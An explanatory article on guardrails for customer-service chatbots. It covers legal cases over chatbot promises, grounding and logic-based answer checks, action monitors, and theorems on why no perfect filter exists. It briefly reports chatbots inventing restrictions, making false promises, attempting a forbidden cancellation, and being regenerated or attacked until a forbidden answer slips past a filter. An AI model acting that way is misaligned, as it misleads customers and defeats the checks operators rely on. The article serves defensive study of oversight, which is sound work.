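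Blocking does make sense for large, rare commitments. BMW Toronto has decided that only human employees will present buy-back offers. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an editorial in a trade magazine, recommends letting an AI system answer routine questions and book appointments, but requiring human approval before it makes a purchase offer, approves credit or changes a contract. A dealership makes few such offers, and one mistake can cost thousands of dollars, so checking each offer is worth a few minutes of an employee's time. The kitchen shop, by contrast, gets thousands of questions about £40 kettles and does not want to pay someone to approve each answer.

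It would be better off showing the filter its policy, which removes the argument's first premise but introduces different kinds of errors.

### How often models break the rules they are given

The usual evidence that wrong commitments by models are not rare comes from τ-bench, a set of tests that Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra published in 2024. One model plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, with a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. A second language model plays the customer. The test then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

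GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent. When the researchers ran each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. Two customers with the same problem could therefore get different treatment from the same agent.

Models improved quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 98% of the telecom tasks and 86.2% of the retail tasks, but only 70% of the airline tasks, on τ²-bench, a 2025 successor to τ-bench that added a telephone company. Models released since then have probably done better.

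Not every failure is a broken policy. An agent can also fail by changing the wrong item or leaving a job half finished, and sometimes the test itself is questionable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test case in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbade. The model upgraded the ticket first, which was allowed, and then changed the flight. The test counted this as a failure because the required response was a refusal. An airline might agree that the model had exploited a loophole, though the customer would consider it good service.

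More importantly for filters, the scoring can miss wrong promises. It checks the database and whether the replies include certain required facts. An agent that makes all the right changes and then wrongly adds "you can claim the difference back within 90 days" can still pass. Air Canada's chatbot, Cursor's bot and Quinn all caused harm through what they said, before anyone had changed a record. To find out how often its chatbot makes such mistakes, an operator has to check a sample of real answers against the policy.

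### Who has to keep the promise

Lawyers disagree about whether BMW Toronto had to honour Quinn's offer. The Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario argues in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* that it didn't (OMVIC registers the province's car salespeople). The association represents dealers, but it relies on an ordinary rule of contract law that a counter-offer rejects the original offer. When Giacomelli asked for more, there was no longer anything to accept. The association adds that nobody signed a contract and that no chatbot is a registered salesperson. A lawyer whom CBC consulted was more sympathetic to the customer, saying he could reasonably think they had an agreement because Quinn had arranged a meeting to "lock in" the deal.

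Whether a chatbot can make a deal for a company may depend on the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, an agent who had no permission to make a deal still binds a business if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe the agent had permission. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a chatbot that issued a code for an 80% discount. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, and the owner refunded it and cancelled the order. A customer might well doubt an 80% discount, but Quinn's price was much less suspicious and came from the dealer's own messaging service. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

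Moffatt's claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which didn't require proof that the chatbot had made a contract. Negligent misrepresentation covers losses that people suffer by relying on a careless false statement. A similar claim would probably have given Giacomelli little compensation, since he still had his car when the dealer withdrew the offer.

No US court appears to have decided a case like Moffatt's, according to the law firm DLA Piper's note *The emerging common law of chatbots* (June 2026). In December 2024, a federal magistrate judge in California rejected one claim based on a chatbot's assurances, against the publishing platform Substack. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) answers "Maybe, but not in this particular case". California has since passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing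 that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. The head of Utah's consumer protection division told the broadcaster KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not be an excuse (*What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*).

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked an AI chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if it was wrong and, as Sixth Tone reports, suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI is not a legal person and that its promise doesn't express its provider's intention. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as based on fault and fairly tolerant of inaccuracy. But Liang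 had asked a general chatbot about a university its provider didn't run, so the ruling doesn't settle what would happen if a Chinese airline's chatbot misstated the airline's own fares.

German courts have been stricter, with courts in Hamburg and Munich ruling against the operators of X's chatbot Grok and Google's AI search summaries over false statements about other organisations. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided the case closest to Moffatt's on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, when someone asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither had completed specialist training. In two other answers, the chatbot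 gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its source material contained no false claims about the doctors, and that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court rejected these arguments as a defence. It said the chatbot was a tool the company used to talk to customers, so its statements were the company's own, and that many people trust an answer more because it comes from a computer. The court left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with leading questions. It ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final in June 2026.

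After the association's first letter, Aesthetify told the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a keyword filter to its output to suppress the word *Facharzt* (specialist doctor). The court treated this as proof that the company could control its chatbot. It added that the company could reasonably have made the fix before launch, since it had been easy.

The court's reasoning counts more heavily against a company that has no filter, so it should not discourage companies from installing one. Aesthetify's filter is crude, though. All three false answers used the plural, *Fachärzte*, which a search for the exact letters "Facharzt" would miss unless the program first turned *ä* into *a*. The court accepted that the changes worked, so the company had presumably dealt with that. But the company had also advertised that some of its other doctors, past and present, were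 specialists. If a patient asks about one of them, the filter will suppress the correct answer too.

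## Checking an answer against records and rules

Vendors sell two kinds of check that compare an answer with a company's policy. A grounding check tests whether a source text supports the answer. A rule check translates the policy into logic and tests whether the answer contradicts it. Either could have caught the false answer Air Canada's chatbot gave about bereavement fares.

### Comparing an answer with a source

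A grounding check usually works like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each short enough to be true or false by itself.
2. A search program finds the passage in the source that is closest in meaning to each claim.
3. A model scores how well the passage supports the claim, from 0 to 1.
4. The program combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold. Here a low score fails, whereas with an abuse classifier a high one does.

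Suppose an airline's policy reads, "We offer reduced fares to customers travelling because of a death in the family. Customers must request the discount before they travel. To request a refund, use our online form." Its chatbot answers, "We offer reduced bereavement fares. If you have already travelled, you can claim the reduced rate within 90 days, using our refund form." With invented but realistic scores, the check might produce this:

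| Claim | Closest passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The airline offers reduced bereavement fares | "We offer reduced fares…" | 0.98 |
| Customers can claim the discount after travelling | "…before they travel" | 0.02 |
| They have 90 days to claim | None | 0.05 |
| They claim with the refund form | "…use our online form" | 0.75 |

The average is 0.45, so the answer fails at a threshold of 0.7. But if the chatbot had added eight correct claims about baggage and check-in, each scoring 0.98, the average would have risen to 0.80 and the false promise would have passed. Using the lowest score instead of the average prevents this, but it also blocks a whole answer whenever the model wrongly scores one claim below the threshold.

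Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check gives each answer one score for how well the source supports it and another for how relevant it is to the question. The operator sets a minimum for each. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the default setting lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. A newer setting tolerates these. An answer that opens with "I'm so sorry for your loss" may therefore get a lower grounding score under the default setting.

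The first step matters because the check never examines a claim that the model didn't extract. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a way to test AI judges, includes sample instructions for this step, under which the model should skip claims that something is not the case unless the source directly contradicts them. The model would still extract "You don't have to ask before you travel", which the airline's policy contradicts, but it would skip "There's no fee for changing your booking", because the policy doesn't mention such fees.

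### How accurate grounding checks are

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful independent comparison. It tested twelve general language models and MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task, on claims from 14 public test sets. The best, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt, reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 88.7 out of 100. MiniCheck reached 81.2. On CoverBench, which has complex claims about things like financial tables, o1 scored only 75.1 and MiniCheck only 59.3.

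About 16% of the examples had wrong or debatable labels. When the researchers corrected or removed these examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth in a ranking of models given no worked examples. Small differences between products on older test sets are therefore weak evidence that one product is better.

Results are worse on whole answers with natural mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,224 answers that three models had written from source texts, and had people label every sentence. Most of the researchers work for Amazon, but they didn't test Amazon's product. The best checker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, caught 82% of the bad answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were bad, for an F1 of 0.69. When the source was longer than 5,000 characters, its F1 fell to 0.62, and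 the other five methods' scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.60.

About 35% of the answers in that test were bad, which implies that the checker flagged roughly 29% of the good ones. If 3% of a shop's promises are wrong, the checker would raise about 25 correct alarms and 285 false ones per 1,000 promises. A real shop should do better, because its returns policy is short, today's models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers deliberately picked questions on which a model's answer differed from the reference answer.

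*RT4CHART* (Yu, 2026) reports better figures for a university-built checker that splits answers into claims. On a set of 408 answers, it caught 71.8% of the bad ones, and 84.5% of its alarms were right. It was much weaker at finding exactly which words were wrong, with an F1 of 0.475 on a larger set. This weakness matters to an operator who wants to repair answers instead of blocking them.

Vendors tend to report better numbers, partly because of how they make their test errors. *Deepchecks* (2026), about a commercial tool of that name, reports scores of 0.84, 0.86 and 0.92 on three test sets. Each score is the chance that the tool ranks a random grounded answer above a random ungrounded one. The tool scored 0.92 on a set whose errors GPT-4 had generated on purpose. Chen and colleagues found that such errors are far easier to detect. A model they fine-tuned for each test set had an F1 of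 0.996 on deliberate errors and 0.66 on the natural errors in their own set. AWS's guide to its grounding check gives no error rates.

### Translating a rule into logic

A rule check replaces the judgement "does this passage support that claim?" with a calculation. Bedrock's version is called Automated Reasoning checks. The operator uploads a policy, and a language model turns it into variables and if-then rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the notation, in which `=>` means "if the first part is true, so is the second". The airline's policy needs three true-or-false variables and two rules:

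`(=> (not requestedBeforeTravel) (not getsDiscount))`

`(=> (and bereavement requestedBeforeTravel) getsDiscount)`

When the chatbot answers, language models translate the conversation into premises, which are the facts of the customer's situation, and claims, which the check has to test. The answer about claiming afterwards becomes:

- Premises: `bereavement` is true and `requestedBeforeTravel` is false.
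- Claim: `getsDiscount` is true.

A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical statements, then checks whether the premise, the claim and the rules can all be true together. The premise is that the customer didn't ask before travelling, so under the first rule `getsDiscount` must be false, but the claim requires it to be true. No values satisfy both, so the check returns INVALID and the rule that the answer broke.

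More generally, the solver tries the rules and premises twice, once with the claim and once with its opposite:

| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | VALID |
| No | Yes | INVALID |
| Yes | Yes | SATISFIABLE |
| No | No | IMPOSSIBLE |

The answer "Yes, you get the discount, because your grandmother died" is SATISFIABLE because it is true if the customer asks in time and false otherwise. The check returns an example of each case, and the chatbot can use these examples to add the missing condition. IMPOSSIBLE means the premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other.

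Unlike the solver's part, the translation isn't mathematically sound, so several models translate the same text independently. If too few of them agree, the check reports the text as ambiguous.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the check works only in English and can't handle streamed text. It also doesn't block anything itself, so the airline's own software has to act on the result.

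### Amazon's test of the rule check

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. Nearly all the researchers work for AWS. They made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing the conclusion, and ran the system on every pair three times.

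The headline result is 99.4% "soundness", which means that in only 0.6% of all decisions did the check approve a wrong answer. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, as the researchers acknowledge. This one approved only 14.9% of the right answers. Here is what the measured rates would mean for 1,000 answers of which 30 are wrong:

| Check | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Not approved |
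|---|---|---|---|
| AWS rule check | 145 | 0.5 | 855 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 533 | 2.6 | 464 |
| MiniCheck | 818 | 10.5 | 171 |

The second row shows the usual alternative, which *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls "policy-as-prompt". It gives a language model the policy and asks whether the answer complies. For the kitchen shop, the rule check lets through one wrong promise in 2,000 answers but leaves most customers waiting for a person, while policy-as-prompt lets through about five and leaves fewer than half waiting. A bank might well prefer the rule check, but a seller of £40 kettles almost certainly wouldn't, especially as the check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

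Human review of the rules helps. The researchers had a language model translate Ryanair's refund policy into rules, which a person then spent several hours correcting. On 62 test statements, the check originally approved 11 of the 44 right ones and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. After the corrections, it approved 20 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The test was small, and the person had seen about two-thirds of the statements while making the corrections.

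The check can also send its findings back to the model for another try. On real companies' policies, three rounds of this raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. With repeated attempts, a weak check can end up approving a bad answer, as with the chatbot that regenerates until its answer passes a filter. The test set contained 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. After up to ten revisions, three of the competing checks had each approved an answer to all 14, while the rule check had approved an answer to one.

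### Wrong answers that still pass

Both checks compare an answer with material the operator supplied, which can be out of date. If the shop has cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 but the filter still has the old page, the filter will approve "You have 60 days" and block the correct answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that an answer can be grounded but incorrect. If the source contains both pages, the checker may find support for either answer. With the rule check, operators can deploy a fixed, numbered version of their rules. This keeps half-finished edits away from customers, but a new returns period doesn't affect the filter until somebody deploys a new version.

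A missing condition is harder for a grounding check to catch than a false one. The airline's policy fully supports the statement "You can get a reduced fare after a death in the family", yet a customer who reads only that may travel first and lose the discount. Some checkers ignore omissions on purpose. *HalluDetect* (2025), a paper about legal chatbots, instructs its checker not to flag partial information if it is accurate. This is understandable, since every answer leaves something out. The rule check handles omissions better because it can return SATISFIABLE, but it approves few answers, partly because it is so demanding.

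Mistranslation can disable the rule check without anyone noticing. Suppose the model turns "Customers must request the discount before they travel" into

`(=> requestedBeforeTravel getsDiscount)`

This rule is subtly wrong because it makes asking early sufficient for the discount, when the policy only makes it necessary. If it is the only rule, the check marks a discount for someone going on holiday as VALID if they ask in time, and it marks the false answer about claiming afterwards as SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. In the Ryanair test, the translation included a general statement that passengers who didn't travel get no refund but missed exceptions elsewhere in the document, so the check rejected a correct answer about a passenger who had been denied boarding.

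Since February 2026, operators have been able to compare each extracted rule with the original wording, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). *interwhen* (2026) goes further by having a model write a formal specification of the policy and a checking program, along with a machine-checked proof that the two agree. Because a model also writes the specification, the proof can't show that the specification matches what the policy's author meant.

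A correct passage may also concern the wrong customer. The kitchen shop's policy for caterers fully supports "You have 60 days", even if the customer asking is not a caterer. A rule with a variable for trade accounts would help, but the check takes its premises from the conversation, so the solver treats a customer's claim that "I run a café" as fact. AWS gives the example of a pupil who can hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the check may find the answer VALID. The shop would have to take the account type from its own records and add it to the text it sends for checking.

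An answer can also use a real figure in the wrong role, as when BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer's loan balance as a price. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), about the software company FlowX, tests a checker that matches the values in an answer against those in the source. That check alone would find C$27,162.79 in the customer's file and count the price as supported. (FlowX's commercial version adds a language model as a judge.) A check that compares whole claims is more likely to catch this error. In an example from AWS, a bank's source lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, and AWS counts the answer "The transaction charges associated with the credit card is 23.99%" as ungrounded. But even a perfect comparison of claims would approve the car offer if an employee's note in the file wrongly gave the balance as the price.

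Finally, a statement can follow from the rules and still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely draw conclusions that don't logically follow, such as when they read "if" as "only if". Take the sentence "If you apply more than 90 days after your trip, you can't get the discount." Under the airline's policy this is true, because nobody who applies after the trip gets the discount, and a solver would return VALID. But almost any customer would conclude that applying after 60 days is fine, which is the same mistake that lost Air Canada its case. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list what readers are likely to infer, then checking those inferences too. They concede that the model may generate irrelevant ones.

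### Prices and refunds outside the model's control

A shop can also arrange things so that the model's words don't move any money. Ordinary programs then make the decisions, and the model only asks for them. With the customer who wants to return a 45-day-old kettle, this could work as follows:

1. The model calls a refund tool and names the order.
2. The tool identifies the customer from the signed-in account and looks up the order: one kettle, £40, bought 45 days ago.
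3. It compares 45 days with the limit of 30 and refuses. For a valid return, it would pay the £40 in the order record, whatever amount the model had asked for.
4. The model receives the reason and explains it to the customer.

The model can write a label such as {PRICE} wherever a price belongs, and a pricing function then fills in the number. A simple filter can block any answer in which the model has typed a sum of money itself, without having to check whether the sum is correct. The filter won't catch phrases such as "half price" or "we'll match any offer", so the payment tool must also ignore any offer in the chatbot's answer.

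The nearest experimental evidence comes from business databases. In *GROUND* (2026), a model writes database queries, and separate software adds the required filters and the limits on which records each user may see. Across 100 invented questions and 40 about real data, no query broke those limits. Systems without this enforcement broke them on 25% to 78% of questions, even when the model had exact definitions of every business measure. The enforced limits also held under deliberate attack. Where the system relied on the model's judgement, it sometimes failed, for instance by inventing a plausible measure that didn't exist. *GROUND* tests its own design, but the pattern is what one would expect, because the model's justifications can't influence a program that doesn't read them.

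The tool still has to limit what it accepts from the model. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, gave small models requests with details missing, such as a flight with no date. Of the 303 tool calls in their main test, 35% used the right tool but filled in a detail the user had never specified. They chose tasks that provoke this error, and larger models probably make it less often. Their detector caught 38.7% of the invented values at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of the other calls. It seems safer to have the model supply as few details as possible. The refund tool, for example, takes the customer and the amount from the shop's records.

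### Approval by a person

When a decision is too large for a fixed limit and too unusual for a formula, the tool can save a draft that only an employee's account can release. For example, a car dealer's chatbot would write "A colleague will send you an offer this afternoon", without giving a figure. Giving the figure "subject to approval" would be worse, because the customer might start making plans around it.

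The employee needs to see the relevant records alongside the message. "We'll buy your X3 for C$27,162.79" can pass a filter and also look reasonable to a tired sales manager. If the screen also shows the dealer's valuation of C$20,000 and the loan balance, labelled separately, the mistake is hard to miss.

People also make mistakes when checking answers, however. The annotators whom Chen and colleagues trained to compare answers with long sources were right only about 77% of the time individually, and 89% when two of them agreed. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts checked claims in research reports, and their accuracy rose to 90.9% over several rounds of auditing. *DeepFact* concludes that experts are better at auditing than at labelling claims in one go. An approval screen should therefore probably show a proposed verdict and the evidence for it, so that the employee can check the verdict and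 dispute it if necessary.

Requests for human approval should also be rare. An employee who approves 300 correct refunds of £40 in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. The shop could let the tool pay refunds of up to £50 that meet the policy and send only larger or irregular ones to a person.

### What the customer has already read

These limits protect the company's money, but they don't stop the chatbot from making false statements. Air Canada's staff refused the discount, as a well-designed refund tool would have, and the airline still lost the case. Limits on refunds also don't help when the chatbot invents a restriction, as Cursor's did.

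Whenever someone asks about bereavement fares, the airline could have a program insert the policy's own sentence, "Customers must request the discount before they travel", and let the model write only the words around it. But the model might still add, "Don't worry about that now, you can sort it out when you're home", so the airline would have to check the model's words as well.

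## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Every filter described so far makes mistakes, and better engineering removes only some of them. Computer scientists have proved that no perfect filter can exist for some policies, although one is easy to write for others.

### When a perfect filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) set out the conditions in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They work with three simplified objects:

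- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and some random choices into a response, and always finishes. It stands for the language model.
- A policy is a set of forbidden responses. All other responses are permitted.
- A guard is a program that takes a prompt and a response, always finishes, and returns either "block" or "pass". It stands for the output filter, which may be a word list or another language model.

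A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden response, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. It is easy to make a guard sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything. A guard that is both is exact, which is what people usually mean by a perfect filter.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any text, always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it. The main theorem is that, for a generator that can produce every finite text, a policy has an exact guard if and only if it is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard will be wrong about infinitely many of the generator's responses.

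If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids a text, the guard can run that algorithm, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids some text *w*.

1. Run the generator on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces *w*. The search must end, because the generator can produce every text.
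2. Give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it.
3. Read off the verdict, which is right because the guard is exact.

This works for any text, so the policy is decidable. The search would be absurdly slow, but the definition sets no time limit.

If the policy is undecidable, the same procedure must be wrong about infinitely many texts, whichever guard it uses. Suppose it were wrong about only 1,000. A program could store those texts in a list and reverse the verdict on each, so it would always be right and the policy would be decidable. The same argument rules out any finite number of errors. Nobody has to know which texts belong on the list, because decidability requires only that a correct program exists. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted responses, so it must block infinitely many of them, and a permissive guard must likewise pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

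Amer and colleagues also show that some ways around the theorem fail. A guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some response. Training the model to avoid forbidden responses doesn't help either, because a model that produced only true sentences of arithmetic would miss infinitely many true ones. And if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can correctly decide for every guard, from its code, whether it is sound.

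### Rules that an algorithm can and can't decide

Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable, because a program can read through the text once and find every match. The kitchen shop can therefore have a perfect filter for the rule "No answer may contain the word 'idiot'". The filter will block a customer's complaint about an idiot driver, but the fault is in the rule rather than the filter.

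A policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no program can list all the truths about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A filter can still check that three £40 kettles cost £120. The difficulty comes from statements about infinitely many numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

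Rules about what a program will do when run are also undecidable in general, which matters for models that write code. Glukhov and colleagues drew this conclusion in *LLM Censorship* (2023) from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs compute. Amer and colleagues prove a version about the actions a program takes, because a program can do harm and then run forever without returning a result.

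The underlying reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were one, somebody could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong. A program could also run some other program with no access to a shop's records, and then delete a customer's order only if that other program stops. A filter that could always tell whether a program will delete an order could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Watching the program run isn't enough, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later.

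Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program, a few lines long, that goes through the even numbers above 2 and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unresolved when he wrote. Nobody had found a counterexample below four quintillion, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but no method can decide every such case.

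Narrower rules can be decidable. For example, a filter can check whether a program deletes an order within its first million steps by running it for that many steps on a copy of the records.

### Why a deployed filter may still work well

The theorem is about the number of texts a guard gets wrong, which can include infinitely many that no customer will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that it implies little about average accuracy. If a collection of texts covers 99.9% of what a chatbot writes, then under any policy, a guard that passes the permitted texts in the collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. But someone must first sort the collection into permitted and forbidden texts, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can sort every collection.

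Real chatbots also have a maximum answer length, so they can produce only finitely many texts, and in principle a table could hold the right verdict for each. In practice nobody could build that table, because a model that chooses from 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of exactly 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random to test how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Of those he could classify, 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught all of them. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones. Random instructions are a poor model of the code a chatbot writes, but the experiment suggests that hard cases are rare unless somebody deliberately constructs them.

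People attack filters on purpose, and a filter that performs well on average may still fail often against them. Suppose that attackers account for one use in 1,000, that they get a forbidden answer past the filter 10% of the time, and that each success costs the company £5,000. The expected loss is at least 50p per use, however rarely the filter makes mistakes with ordinary customers. This is also true for decidable policies if the filter in use is imperfect.

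The US standards agency, NIST, publicised a stronger claim about attackers in June 2026, when it announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which adapts Gödel's theorem, doesn't establish this. It shows that a checker can't verify certain statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". Those statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter doesn't need to verify them to recognise the prompt as forbidden. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's argument applies to them, yet a simple word search finds every one. He advises continuing to look for new attacks and update the guardrails, which is sensible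 with or without the proof.

### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A filter can't always tell from a program's code whether the program will delete an order, but the shop can still prevent the deletion with a monitor, which Amer and colleagues define as a program that checks each action just before it happens and can stop it. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the rule forbids.

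A trivial algorithm can enforce the rule "never delete an order". The monitor stops the program just before it deletes an order, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. This prevents every violation and never interrupts a program that would have obeyed the rule. It works only if the operator lists the forbidden actions and the monitor can detect and stop every action.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial monitor of this kind. It checks every tool call that passes through a gateway, using rules kept outside the chatbot's code. The rules are written in a language called Cedar. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let only a user called John process refunds, and only refunds of "$500 or less". But the condition in the code is `context.input.amount < 500`, which would stop John from processing a refund of exactly $500. The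 gateway can enforce that condition perfectly and still break the rule that AWS described. Amer and colleagues point out that exact enforcement doesn't show that anybody wrote the right rule.

*NOMOS* (2026) tested a monitor with ten rules that software had compiled from an airline's written policy. For one model, the share of record-changing tool calls that broke the policy fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, according to a separate checker that the researchers wrote by hand. Only 28 such calls got through, and two of them were violations, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 23%. Presumably the ten rules didn't cover everything the checker did. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden actions can also help a chatbot complete more tasks correctly, because a wrong change to a record may be impossible to repair.

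A monitor that can only allow or block actions can't enforce some rules about them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When a payment is about to go out, the monitor can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. It can't reverse the payment after allowing it, but blocking it may stop a valid payment. The operator could avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation to come before the payment.

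A monitor also has no advantage over a filter when the harmful action is sending a message, because it would have to judge the text before delivery, as a filter does. Amer and colleagues prove that an undecidable policy on texts stays undecidable for a monitor. The refund tool described earlier can therefore stop an unauthorised payment but not a message that promises one.

### Filters that would take too long

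A filter that takes too long to run is useless to a chatbot. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any language model, there could be a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. A filter is efficient if its running time grows only moderately as the task gets bigger. The result also covers filters that run for longer than the model itself. As Amer and colleagues note, efficient filters may be impossible even where exact ones exist.

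The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. Like many assumptions in cryptography, this one is unproven. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI could end encryption as we know it* says that even the basic security of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages online, remains an open mathematical question.

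The result also concerns a model and a standard of harm that the researchers designed to defeat filters. They acknowledge that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They conclude that external filters can't make AI safe, but the theorem shows only that efficient filters fail for some possible models. It doesn't show how well they work for the models people use.

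Pérez-Acle proves something similar without cryptography. If every program may run for only an hour, a checker can decide whether a program breaks a rule by running it for an hour. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case. Given a faster checker, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Practical checkers save time by leaving some programs undecided or by accepting some errors.

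### What limits a check on refund promises

People often run these results together with the earlier argument about two shops whose chatbots give identical answers under different policies. But the obstacles are different, and so are the remedies:

| Obstacle | Example | Would unlimited computing time help? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm exists | Will this program ever delete an order? | No | A monitor that stops the deletion |
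| No fast algorithm exists | Will it delete an order within a year of running? | Yes | A shorter time limit for the program |
| The facts are missing | Can this customer still return her kettle? | No | The returns policy and the order record |

When a filter checks an ordinary refund promise, the obstacle is missing facts. Comparing 45 days with 30 takes almost no time, and no theorem about undecidability prevents it. But if the filter doesn't have the two numbers, more computing time won't supply them.

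The theorem on exact guards does not directly cover this case. It treats a policy as a fixed set of texts, but "You have 60 days" is false at one shop and true at another. If the operator adds the returns limit and the order details to the text, the rule becomes a fixed set that is easy to decide. Pérez-Acle calls the obstacle in his own theorems "computational, not informational", because his gatekeeper is given the rule, the whole program and unlimited time. The shop's filter instead lacks the information it needs for an easy check.

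*LedgerAgent* (2026) shows that such a decision becomes simple once the facts are on record. In one test, a customer pressed an airline's chatbot to cancel a booking. The record showed a basic economy fare, booked more than 24 hours earlier without insurance, on a flight the airline had not cancelled. The chatbot attempted the cancellation anyway, but a monitor checked those details against the policy and blocked it. The chatbot then explained the rule to the customer.

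Ray proves a version of the earlier limit on filters that lack facts. For any given information and any tolerated rate of misses, no rule or combination of models that uses only that information can reduce the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum.

A filter's training data can also lack necessary information. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, 2025) uses a theoretical model of learning to show that a detector of false statements generally can't succeed if it learns only from correct statements, but can if experts also supply false statements labelled as false. The shop therefore has good reason to record its chatbot's wrong promises, though those records won't show when a new customer bought her kettle.

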